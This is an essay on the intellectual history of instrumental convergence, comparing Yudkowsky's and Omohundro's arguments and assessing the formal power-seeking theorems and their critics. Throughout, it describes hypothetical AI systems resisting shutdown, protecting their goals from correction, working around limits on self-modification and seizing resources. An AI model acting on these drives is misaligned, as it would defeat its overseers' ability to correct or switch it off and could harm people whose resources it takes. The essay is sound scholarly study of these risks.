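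Some people who saw this work were well placed to pass it on. The opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* include praise from Drexler and from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky thanked Goertzel, Bostrom and Hibbard, among others, for comments on the 2006 draft. Goertzel later co-edited the 2008 conference proceedings in which Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives".

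### Priority

On dates alone, the institute was first. By 2001 Yudkowsky had published the claim that many kinds of goals lead to the same subgoals, which he called "convergent", and had given reasons and exceptions. He covered four of the five subgoals Bostrom listed in 2012. He omitted only technological perfection, which is close to his general point about effectiveness.

His account had two gaps. He listed survival as a convergent subgoal, but his discussion of convergence did not cover what happens when an operator tries to switch the machine off. He also assumed a machine that already weighs its actions against a fixed final goal, and gave no reason to expect that AI systems built differently would come to behave this way. Omohundro tried to supply such a reason, and the institute credited him for it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky,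 Shulman and colleagues (2010) recommended Omohundro's 2008 paper on the tendency of self-modifying systems to approximate optimizers.

They also cited Omohundro for the danger that AI systems will find other uses for the resources people need to live, which Yudkowsky himself had described in 2001. They did not cite *Creating Friendly AI* at all. They may have thought a paper in conference proceedings was a more respectable reference than a nine-year-old document the institute had published itself. Readers who followed the institute's references would have traced the argument to Omohundro, which may be why later histories, such as the one by Burden and colleagues, begin with him.

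## Did Omohundro reach the basic AI drives on his own?

Steve Omohundro probably worked out the core of his argument himself, using economic theory and starting from his company's work on programs that rewrite their own code, but the record can't prove it. He presented the argument at the Singularity Institute's conference in September 2007, and he was on the institute's advisory board by the start of October. Carl Shulman, who later became a visiting fellow at the institute, also contributed to the version Omohundro presented in 2008.

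### The chess robot

Omohundro gave the clearest short version of the argument in a ten-minute talk at AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Memphis in March 2008, and published it as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might wish he were talking about chess machines. Omohundro answered that even a chess robot, unless its designers were very careful, would stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

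Omohundro assumed only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. "I don't care what the goal is," he said, and he didn't mind whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Such a robot has a strong reason to improve itself, because it would benefit from an improvement for the rest of its future. Suppose it plays 100 games a day and could double its speed by spending ten days rewriting its code. It would miss 1,000 games during the rewrite, make them up over the next ten days, and play 100 extra games every day after that.

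Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid a robot to modify itself. If designers blocked the robot's access to its own code, an intelligent machine would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it could build a separate program to do the computations it could not do, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify only that layer.

Rewriting itself is also risky for the robot. If a change slightly altered its goal, it would play badly, by its present standards, from then on. Its later versions will make changes too, and they may damage a goal that is only implicit in an algorithm. The robot therefore has reason to state its goals explicitly. If it must play checkers as well as chess, it also needs a way to weigh one game against the other. A utility function meets both needs by giving each outcome a number.

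### Why circular preferences are expensive

The robot now has a reason to write down its goals, and Omohundro used a travel example to give it a reason to pursue them consistently. In the example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No utility function can describe these preferences, because they form a circle and each city would need a higher number than itself.

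Suppose the agent is in Chicago with $300 and will pay $1 for any move to a city it prefers. It pays $1 to go to New York, another to go to Memphis, and a third to return to Chicago. It is back where it started but has $3 less, and after 100 rounds it has no money left. Omohundro spoke of wasted time and energy instead of dollars, but he also pointed out that other agents could deliberately exploit such preferences.

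An agent with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited in a similar way. A gambler who gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance of winning will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first horse wins, and another 60 cents for the same ticket on the second horse. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together pay $1, so the gambler loses 20 cents whichever horse wins. Omohundro called such offers "Dutch bets".

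An agent with none of these weaknesses, according to the expected utility theorem, must behave as if it had a utility function *U* and a set of probabilities for what might happen. It acts as if it chose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent gives to *o* if it takes action *a*. It must also update its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something new.

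The theorem is much older than Omohundro's argument. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began this line of work in the 1940s, deriving the theorem from axioms, rules that any rational person supposedly accepts. Economists teach it to every graduate student. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, objected that nobody can assume that an AI system with a complicated history obeys a list of axioms, and said it is easier to show that the system loses something by breaking them. He restated the proof in terms of "vulnerabilities", which he defined as anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it. *Scientific Contributions*, an overview of his research on his website, describes the result as a new version of the theorem that relies only on avoiding exploitation.

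A weakness does no harm until something exposes it. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Evolution had not prepared the bird for shiny bumpers because its ancestors never met any. Competition between companies or people has the same limit, since rivals exploit only the weaknesses they have already found. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them in advance. Omohundro therefore expected self-improvement to turn AI systems of every design into something close to rational economic agents.

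### What would the robot protect?

A robot that maximizes expected utility has reason to protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one would work toward something else. Omohundro imagined a book lover whom a malicious arsonist turns into a burner of books. In the Summit talk he suggested that machines would copy their utility functions and lock the copies away. He knew of three exceptions, which he thought were rare:

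- The utility function might refer to itself. A machine whose only goal is for its stored utility function to read zero can achieve that goal by changing the function.
- Storing the utility function might take up a lot of space. The machine could then gain by deleting parts that it never expects to use.
- A new goal might deter an enemy. Suppose that a thief can take $10 from a machine, which would have to spend $50 to catch the thief. The thief knows that the machine won't bother. If the machine starts to value revenge for its own sake and proves this to the thief, the thief has a reason to stay away.

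Omohundro credited the revenge case to Shulman. Bostrom's exceptions of 2012 include the storage problem and a close relative of Shulman's case.

The argument for self-preservation is simpler. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so actions that lead to shutdown score very low by its utility function. Finally, almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). A goal about chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting these resources.

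At the Summit, Omohundro had grouped these tendencies into four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He said they would arise in agents that sought money, peace, happiness, proofs or chess victories, if more resources would help with the goal. He called them drives because an agent will follow them unless its goals give it an explicit reason not to. This general argument is as strong as Yudkowsky's from 2001 and more detailed.

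Omohundro's argument includes a theorem that an agent without vulnerabilities maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Instrumental convergence also requires that most utility functions favor survival or more resources. The theorem doesn't show this, and Omohundro argued for it informally. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his paper, accordingly classified his case as philosophical argument and expert judgment.

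### Do real systems have to maximize expected utility?

The main objection to the derivation is that real systems can avoid ruin without becoming expected-utility maximizers. The traveler with circular preferences could refuse to return to a city that it had paid to leave. Starting from Chicago, it would pay $2, stop in Memphis and keep the remaining $298. Its preferences would still be circular, so no utility function would describe them. A machine that never meets anyone offering such trades may also have little reason to fix the flaw. Omohundro partly conceded this when he said that a machine would remove its irrationalities if doing so didn't take too many resources.

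The theorem also permits almost any behavior. A machine that switches itself off as soon as it can maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest value to being off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions similar cases, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. To derive the drives from rationality, Omohundro also needed the premise that most goals are unlike these.

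Omohundro answered the objection about real systems by saying that he was describing where self-improvement leads, not how existing programs work. He granted at the Summit that people are poor examples of the rational agent in economics textbooks, but he expected AI systems to fit the description much better because they could find and repair their own faults.

One can also defend the drives without assuming perfect rationality. A program that plans ahead even roughly can predict that it will win no games while it is off. This is enough for the chess robot, but it doesn't support Omohundro's broader claim that systems of any design will eventually plan this way. His argument about survival and resources seems solid to the extent that a machine pursues lasting goals, but his argument that self-improvement will produce such a machine seems less solid.

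Some critics criticize a broader claim than the one Omohundro made. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on an academic blog, summarizes his paper as saying that existing kinds of AI systems are goal-seeking, and that for such systems the goal always justifies the means. Omohundro's claim did cover the systems his Memphis audience was building, but only once they became "sufficiently powerful".

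Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the first step, that an AI will want to improve itself. Salib treats talk of an AI's fears and reasons as a metaphor, and assumes only that a capable agent will act as if it had them. Omohundro's own premises allow this objection. If a slight change to a robot's goal would be a disaster by its present standards, and the robot can't tell how rewriting its code would affect that goal, it has a reason to leave the code alone. Omohundro expected such a machine to study itself in detail before changing anything, but this helps only if the machine can learn what the change would do to its goal.

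### From the Summit to the published paper

Omohundro's papers and talks on the subject appeared within about six months:

- On September 5, 2007, The Kurzweil Library's *Steve Omohundro* (2007) reported on a podcast in which he said that his company, Self-Aware Systems, was developing AI that understood its own behavior and worked to improve itself. His example was Microsoft Windows, which cannot work out why it has crashed, so that a human engineer has to fix it.
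- On September 9 he gave the Summit talk in San Francisco and told the audience that he had written a paper with all the mathematical details in an appendix.
- On October 1 a post on his company's site, Omohundro's *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), described him as a member of the institute's advisory board.
- On October 5 he posted the paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007).
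- Later that month, on October 24, he spoke at Stanford. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, approached self-improving AI through software synthesis and the unreliability of existing code.
- Also in October, the institute recorded a 25-minute interview with him about self-improving AI and its effects on society, which Omohundro (2009) posted as *SIAI Interview with Steve Omohundro*.
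- On November 30 he posted a more direct version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007).
- In January 2008 he revised both papers, the Summit paper on the 21st and the newer one on the 25th. The newer paper came out in the AGI-08 proceedings in February, and he gave the Memphis talk on March 3.

The revisions probably explain why Bostrom's bibliography dates the Summit paper to 2008 while other sources date it to 2007. They also mean that the online copy, which is from at least three and a half months after Omohundro joined the advisory board, can't establish what he had written before the Summit.

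The transcript of the Summit talk is better evidence. It contains the restated theorem, the four drives, the protection of utility functions, and the example of a chess program that tries to protect itself from shutdown, although its programmer never imagined it would. Omohundro therefore had the core of the argument by September 9, before the institute interviewed him. He can't have learned it at the conference either, because the paper already existed and he handed it out there.

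The months before the conference are harder to assess. Omohundro must have had some contact with the organizers to be on the program, and the post of October 1 doesn't give the date he joined the advisory board. People at the Summit also knew of the general worry. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, wrote that participants were pondering whether a machine might turn the entire Earth, people included, into computronium. Yudkowsky had quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, and Omohundro referred to this in his talk.

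The AGI-08 conference in Memphis drew on largely the same people. Franklin's call for papers went out on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. *The Basic AI Drives* was listed among the workshop papers, along with work by Goertzel and Hibbard, who had both commented on Yudkowsky's 2006 draft. By the time the paper appeared in print, Omohundro belonged to a community that knew the institute's ideas well.

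### What did Shulman add?

Omohundro opened the Memphis talk by saying that comments from people in the room, "particularly Carl Schulman" (the transcript's misspelling of Shulman), had led to a number of additions to the paper on his website. The only addition he identified in the talk was the revenge case. He did not say that Shulman had helped with the expected utility theorem, self-preservation or the need for resources.

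Shulman's known contribution is a limit on one drive, and the argument works without it. His other additions may have mattered more, but they could have been the source of the four drives only if he had advised Omohundro before the Summit. Nothing in the two talks suggests that he had.

It is also unclear whether Shulman's help counts as help from the institute. He was one of its visiting fellows by the time he wrote the 2010 overview of AI risk with Yudkowsky and colleagues, but that doesn't establish any formal tie in March 2008. He could have been an interested reader who joined the institute later, or already part of its discussions.

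Two years after Memphis, Shulman (2010) published his own analysis of the drives, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argued that they are less threatening when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An attack is then less likely to succeed, and the AI also has less reason to attempt one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 60. If its chance of winning is *p*, attacking has an expected utility of 100*p*, so it does better to attack only if *p* is above 0.6. If people offered it a better bargain, worth 80, *p* would have to be above 0.8. The drive to acquire resources is the same in both cases, but whether it leads to conflict depends on the alternatives.

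Omohundro had similar ideas before there was any sign of Shulman's influence. In the Summit talk he described "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its stores of energy so that only it can use them. If a stronger system invades, the weak one throws away the key and the energy becomes worthless, so the stronger system has more to gain from trade than from conquest.

### How close is his version to Yudkowsky's?

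Yudkowsky and Omohundro reached similar conclusions through different reasoning. In the table, the first content column describes the document Yudkowsky published in 2001, and the second describes Omohundro's talks and papers.

| | 2001 | 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A machine that already weighs its actions against fixed final goals | A goal-seeking system of any design, which self-improvement makes more rational |
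| Vocabulary | Supergoals, convergent subgoals, computronium | Utility functions, vulnerabilities, drives, free energy |
| Reason to survive | The world should contain a capable agent with these goals | A machine that is off achieves nothing |
| Tendencies | Survival, self-improvement, keeping the same goals, curiosity, converting matter | Efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity, with separate treatment in 2008 of self-improvement and protecting goals |
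| Exceptions | Goals that a machine can complete for good; a goal of ending its own existence | Goals about the utility function itself; storage costs; deterring enemies |

The most telling difference between the two lists is in their exceptions, which concern survival in Yudkowsky's and goal preservation in Omohundro's. Someone working from the 2001 text would probably have kept its exception for a machine that finishes its task for good, since it is obvious and useful. Omohundro's talks were short, so its absence from his list isn't proof, but the two men seem to have approached the problem separately.

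Omohundro's version also fits his earlier career. Before 2007 he wrote a book on the geometry of physical systems, worked on the geometry of thermodynamics, designed programming languages, and built systems that learned to read lips. He was one of the seven original developers of the mathematical software Mathematica. His published work shows where he got his methods, but it doesn't show the idea developing gradually, because the earliest paper on self-improving AI in *Scientific Contributions* is the one from the Summit.

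Omohundro used those tools throughout. In the Summit talk he derived a "resource balance principle" from the efficiency drive. A designer of a human body has to divide the available space between the heart and the lungs. If a little more heart would add more to the body's expected utility than the same amount of lung, the designer should enlarge the heart and shrink the lungs until the two gains are equal. Omohundro applied the same rule to computer memory and to the length of words. Economists use this rule constantly, and it plays no part in Yudkowsky's account of convergent subgoals. The one striking overlap with earlier discussion is the chess example. Minsky had reportedly used a chess machine to make a similar point, but AI researchers have used chess as an example for so long that the overlap is little evidence of borrowing.

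### Three possible histories

The most generous account is that Omohundro discovered the drives entirely independently. His company was trying to build software that could improve itself, so he had a practical reason to ask what such software would do after many rounds of improvement. He drew most of the answer from economic theory. The wiki on LessWrong, a forum close to the institute, describes him as the first to explore the idea. The dates contradict this, but the description suggests that people who knew Yudkowsky's work did not think Omohundro had taken the argument from him.

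The opposite account is that Omohundro's work drew on the institute's ideas. By 2007 Yudkowsky's argument had been in print for six years, and someone in these circles could easily have heard it in a sentence or two. Omohundro's different premises don't rule this out, because someone who has heard that machines with almost any goal would resist shutdown can derive the conclusion again from economics. The vocabulary and derivation would then be original, but the question, and perhaps the answer, would have come from someone else.

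The documents best fit the view that Omohundro developed the core of the argument independently and received help later. The core was complete by the Summit and used methods he already knew, and the only contribution he credited to someone else in the Memphis talk was a refinement. The institute also gave him an audience for his first paper on the subject, but that was much less help than supplying the argument or the question would have been.

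New evidence about the months before the Summit could overturn this judgment. A draft or letter from before Omohundro's first contact with the institute would greatly strengthen the case for independence, while an email explaining convergent subgoals to him would almost rule it out. The acknowledgements in the 2008 paper are no substitute for such evidence, because he was already advising the institute by then. In the Summit and Memphis talks, he explained why he believed the argument but not when he first thought of it.

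## Are the power-seeking theorems independent confirmation?

The theorems confirm parts of the argument, but they are not independent discoveries of it. In four papers between 2016 and 2023, researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, agents with many different goals would take resources, keep their options open or avoid shutdown. The proofs don't rely on Omohundro's reasoning or on Yudkowsky's. But the researchers already had the conclusion, from Omohundro and Bostrom or from one another, and looked for models in which they could prove it.

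### Resources in a region the agent ignores

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and actions can require or produce resources. The agent picks the plan with the highest total utility, summed over the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same utility.

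Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to, even if people live there, when two conditions hold. Taking the resources must return at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. The agent must also be able to use the resources in a plan for the other regions that scores higher than every plan without them. The proof takes a few lines, because any plan that leaves the region alone has to do without its resources and therefore scores lower. They also proved that an agent that cares about the region to some extent still takes the resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

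Their example is a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns all the bits there, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s. If it does care about the region, it sets some of the bits to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. Both outcomes harm anyone who had other plans for those bits.

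Benson-Tilsen and Soares granted that the theorems aren't difficult and would seem trivial to people who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model does make one dispute more precise. Some critics had argued that powerful machines would trade with people instead of robbing them. In the model, the agent trades only if trade brings in more than force would.

The result applies whenever resources are useful enough. It doesn't involve a count of goals, so the premise that resources are useful for most goals remains as informal as it was in Omohundro's papers. The model also has little to do with survival. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so it can die only if the modeler adds a special rule that takes away its actions.

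### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues did count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), a much broader version of which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2021. They used the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent moves among a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest total discounted reward.

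They defined the agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a random reward function, *V\**(*s*, γ) is the total reward an optimal policy for *R* would earn starting from *s*, and E is the average over all reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

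Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. A machine that can choose which of two states to settle in gets the larger of two such numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options gives the agent more power under most reward functions. They also considered an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Most reward functions give such an agent reason not to settle in a particular state if it could settle in several others. Modelers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player next to a ghost might die by going left, but could reach thousands of long-run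 outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions favor going elsewhere, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

The proof takes any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state where the agent could settle if it stayed on. The new function makes staying on the best choice. Different original functions produce different new ones, so at least as many functions favor staying on as favor shutdown. The paper uses "most" in this sense throughout. For any assignment of rewards to states, it counts how many reshufflings of the same rewards favor each choice.

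The choice that gives more power is sometimes the worse one, so the result isn't true by definition. In an example from the paper's appendix, one route leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three destinations, and another leads more directly to two of them. The junction gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is a detour unless the agent wants the third destination, so the direct route is better in two cases out of three.

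### One shutdown outcome or three?

A smaller example shows what the theorem assumes. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and shutdown comes first in six of them. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, staying on is best three times out of four. Swapping outcomes gives the same answer, because exchanging shutdown with each of the other three outcomes in those six rankings produces the remaining 18.

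Now suppose the agent can shut down in three ways: it can keep its memory, erase it, or hand it to another machine. If it ranks these separately, there are six outcomes, and staying on is best in only 3 cases out of 6. All three ways of shutting down give the operators what they wanted, but counting them separately removes the bias against shutdown.

The agent must also be able to choose among the outcomes. If chance decides which of the three kinds of shutdown occurs, the agent has to judge shutdown by their average utility. When each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average of three utilities exceeds the highest of three others only one time in six. In every case in the table, an agent that stays on can choose among three outcomes.

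| What shutdown leads to | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|
| One outcome | 3 in 4 |
| Three outcomes, and the agent chooses | 3 in 6 |
| Nine outcomes, and the agent chooses | 3 in 12 |
| Three outcomes, and chance decides | 5 in 6 |

These figures are probabilities only if every ranking is equally likely. The theorem doesn't need that assumption because it only counts reward functions, but we can't predict from a count which one an agent will have. Turner and colleagues pointed out that some reshufflings may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

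The number of outcomes isn't completely arbitrary, because it depends on which outcomes the agent can tell apart. A machine that gets its rewards from its sensor readings receives no readings once it is off, so it seems fair to treat shutdown as one outcome. The choice is harder for a machine with goals about the world, because the world goes on after the machine is off, and the machine may be able to influence it in many ways before shutdown.

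### Imperfect and trained agents

Real agents rarely follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. If every setting that leads to death has at least *n* reshufflings that lead to survival, and no two of these reshufflings coincide, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

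In their example, Pac-Man chooses among a ghost, a cherry and an apple, which have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the ghost the highest utility, and the other four give it to a fruit. The theorem also covers some learning algorithms that only approximate the best choice, but not a procedure that picks the ghost whatever the utilities are.

The theorem also covers agents without goals. A procedure that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random still chooses a fruit two times in three, so it counts as retargetable. Such a procedure tends to survive even though it has no goal that survival would serve. The theorem shows that many kinds of machine would usually end up in the larger set of outcomes, but instrumental convergence also requires that they do so because it serves their goals.

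The result also depends on what one reshuffles. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. If one reshuffles values attached to the actions, most settings favor one of the four fatal actions. If one reshuffles values attached to later situations, most settings favor the ladder, because only a player who survives can reach most of those situations.

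Turner and Tadepalli thought retargetability over later outcomes was both the more worrying kind and the more useful. People value a learning algorithm partly because they can direct it to many tasks. DQN, an older algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to anything outside. They speculated that better algorithms would be easier to direct and would therefore seek power more often.

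Neither paper considered how training affects an agent's goals. Engineers reward the behavior they want rather than picking reward functions at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered all the reward functions that fit an agent's behavior in training. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. An agent that has learned to reach the end will run past a coin placed elsewhere.

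Training also doesn't limit the rewards for situations it never includes. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to *n* states that it could keep revisiting. Swapping rewards among these states and shutdown doesn't change the agent's behavior in training, so the swapped reward functions still fit that behavior. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the functions that favor one choice over the other therefore favor avoiding shutdown. If *n* is 3, that is three in four, as in the example with four outcomes.

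The result depends on many assumptions: the agent learns a goal, gives great weight to the future, never receives a negative reward, and can't get back from the new situation to a familiar one. It also assumes that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, which favors staying on. In the model of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that is off keeps collecting its reward.

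The hardest assumption to accept is that a trained system's goal is selected at random from all the goals consistent with its training. Real training methods may strongly favor some of these goals over others, and Krakovna and Kramar called for research into how likely their assumptions are to hold.

### How much do the theorems show?

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI threatens humanity. He had already criticized them in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most agents will pursue it. Both are weaker than the claim that most agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could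 get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

He is right that the theorems don't establish the claim about humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they didn't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone. But his objection is much weaker against the part of instrumental convergence about shutdown, because a machine could have reason to resist being switched off without wanting to control the world.

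Thorstad also considers an extreme case of multiplying shutdown outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor going there. Anyone who takes this as a reason to expect agents to go there has an easy way to remove the danger. Others may reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all much alike. In that case, the number of states was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

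This is a serious objection to treating the theorems' ratios as probabilities, but it weakens the informal argument less. A machine that wants paperclips would give all the dream states the same low value because none contains paperclips, and it would stay out of Dreamland for the reason Omohundro gave. Under real goals, similar outcomes do have similar values, which undermines the counting but can also give a machine more reason to stay switched on.

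The objection about reshuffling is harder to answer. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it isn't just luck that they aren't. If blackmail and murder are also options, most reshufflings of his values favor a crime, but he is no more dangerous than before.

Krakovna and Kramar's possible reply is that training might fix an agent's values only in the situations it covers. This reply works to the extent that training leaves the agent's values in other situations to chance. Thorstad expects training on vast amounts of human text to shape those values better than chance would. The theorem can't settle the disagreement because it assumes they are chosen at random.

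Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studied an agent with randomly selected desires and found some biases that do support instrumental convergence, such as a tendency to preserve its desires. The agent is also biased toward choices that leave less to chance, which can conflict with keeping options open. In replies to readers of a draft, Gallow explained that an early action that allows more choices later has more plans in its favor but is less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

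Readers objected that Gallow treated the value of each possible world as independent of the others, whereas real agents value similar worlds similarly. He agreed that his probability distribution over desires was the right thing to challenge, and asked what distribution critics would use instead. The same question applies to the theorems, because "most goals" has no definite meaning without a way to count or weigh them.

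In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defended a limited version of the claim. He objected that the earlier theorems made quite specific assumptions about agents' goals and situations. He instead used a decision tree of choices and chance events. He assumed that the agent cares only about the final outcome and that its goals are random, with no outcome favored in advance.

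In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the first. If the more powerful position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this definition, because a machine that stays on could do nothing and so bring about roughly what would have happened if it had been shut down. Splitting shutdown into more outcomes doesn't weaken this argument, as long as a machine that stays on could still bring about each of them.

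Real choices rarely fit this definition, because most open some possibilities and close others. When Tarsney relaxed the definition to let outcomes be swapped, the agent was at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, but not always more likely. He also proved that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. So we often can't predict what a machine will do from the fact that power is a convergent goal, though we can predict more about machines with a good chance of near-absolute power.

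The models of reward and of decision trees keep the agent's goals fixed, so they don't show that it would protect those goals. The bias toward preserving desires that Gallow finds suggests that it would. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It might mean raising the probability of achieving the goal, or something else.

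Turner came to doubt that his first theorem was useful. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his LessWrong post about it, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he thought its treatment of reward was badly unrealistic. Reward changes an agent during training by reinforcing some of its behavior, and the agent needn't end up pursuing reward as a goal. A theorem about perfect reward maximizers may therefore not describe any agent that people train. Turner thought more highly of his paper with Tadepalli, which doesn't assume that agents are optimal.

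### Where did the theorems come from?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares both listed MIRI as an affiliation and set out to demonstrate "Omohundro's thesis" with formal models. Their work was not independent of earlier discussion, because they had both the question and the answer before they began and worked on it at an institute that existed to study the danger from AI.

Turner and colleagues had looser ties to the institute. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as a student of Prasad Tadepalli, one of his coauthors. The other coauthors were at Mississippi State and Berkeley. None of them listed MIRI as an affiliation, though an affiliation doesn't show where someone worked before.

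The question, however, clearly came from earlier arguments about AI. The paper's first sentence attributes the hypothesis to Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example follows. The LessWrong post begins with Omohundro's 2008 paper, and Turner thanked Omohundro, among others, for feedback on a later version. *Optimal Policies* also uses Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents the theorem as a formal statement of Bostrom's thesis.

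Turner had funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both exist because of concern about humanity's long-term future. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, funded Turner and two coauthors. Tadepalli, an established computer scientist who helped prove the theorem, had funding from the US National Science Foundation, but he may have come to the question through Turner, his student.

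The next two papers came from the same circle. Turner and Tadepalli generalized the earlier theorem and opened their paper by citing Bostrom and Russell. Krakovna and Kramar worked at DeepMind, an industrial AI lab, but they took their definitions and main theorem from Turner and Tadepalli's paper and thanked Turner for feedback. Krakovna had earlier given Turner and colleagues feedback on their paper.

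The method of proof is nevertheless independent of the older arguments. Swapping rewards does not draw on Omohundro's analysis of circular preferences, and it addresses a gap in his case, since he never proved that most utility functions favor survival. Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that someone might measure convergence across a population of goals, and Turner and colleagues did something close to that almost two decades later. Attempting a proof can also expose mistakes in an informal argument, as when the detour example showed that seeking power is not always best.

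The power-seeking theorems are weaker confirmation than a chance discovery would have been, because the researchers knew what they hoped to prove and could choose their models accordingly. Turner and colleagues preferred their definition of power to an older measure called empowerment partly because it gave more intuitive answers. They made part of the argument rigorous, but that is little evidence about whether people who had never heard the argument would have thought of it.

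More recent work draws on the same sources. Tarsney took his methods from decision theory but his question from Omohundro and Bostrom. *The Veto Variable* (2026) builds on the theorems about optimal and trained agents, and describes power-seeking as already proved in those settings. Some critics also have ties to the field. Gallow wrote his draft during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

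One older theorem does have a separate origin. In the 1960s I. J. Good, who also wrote the story about the machine that arranges to stay on, proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The agent can always ignore what it learns, so the result holds whatever its goals are. Tarsney treats gathering information as a convergent instrumental goal for essentially the same reason. Good's theorem therefore covers one of the means on Bostrom's list and predates the Singularity Institute by more than thirty years, but it implies nothing about survival or resources.

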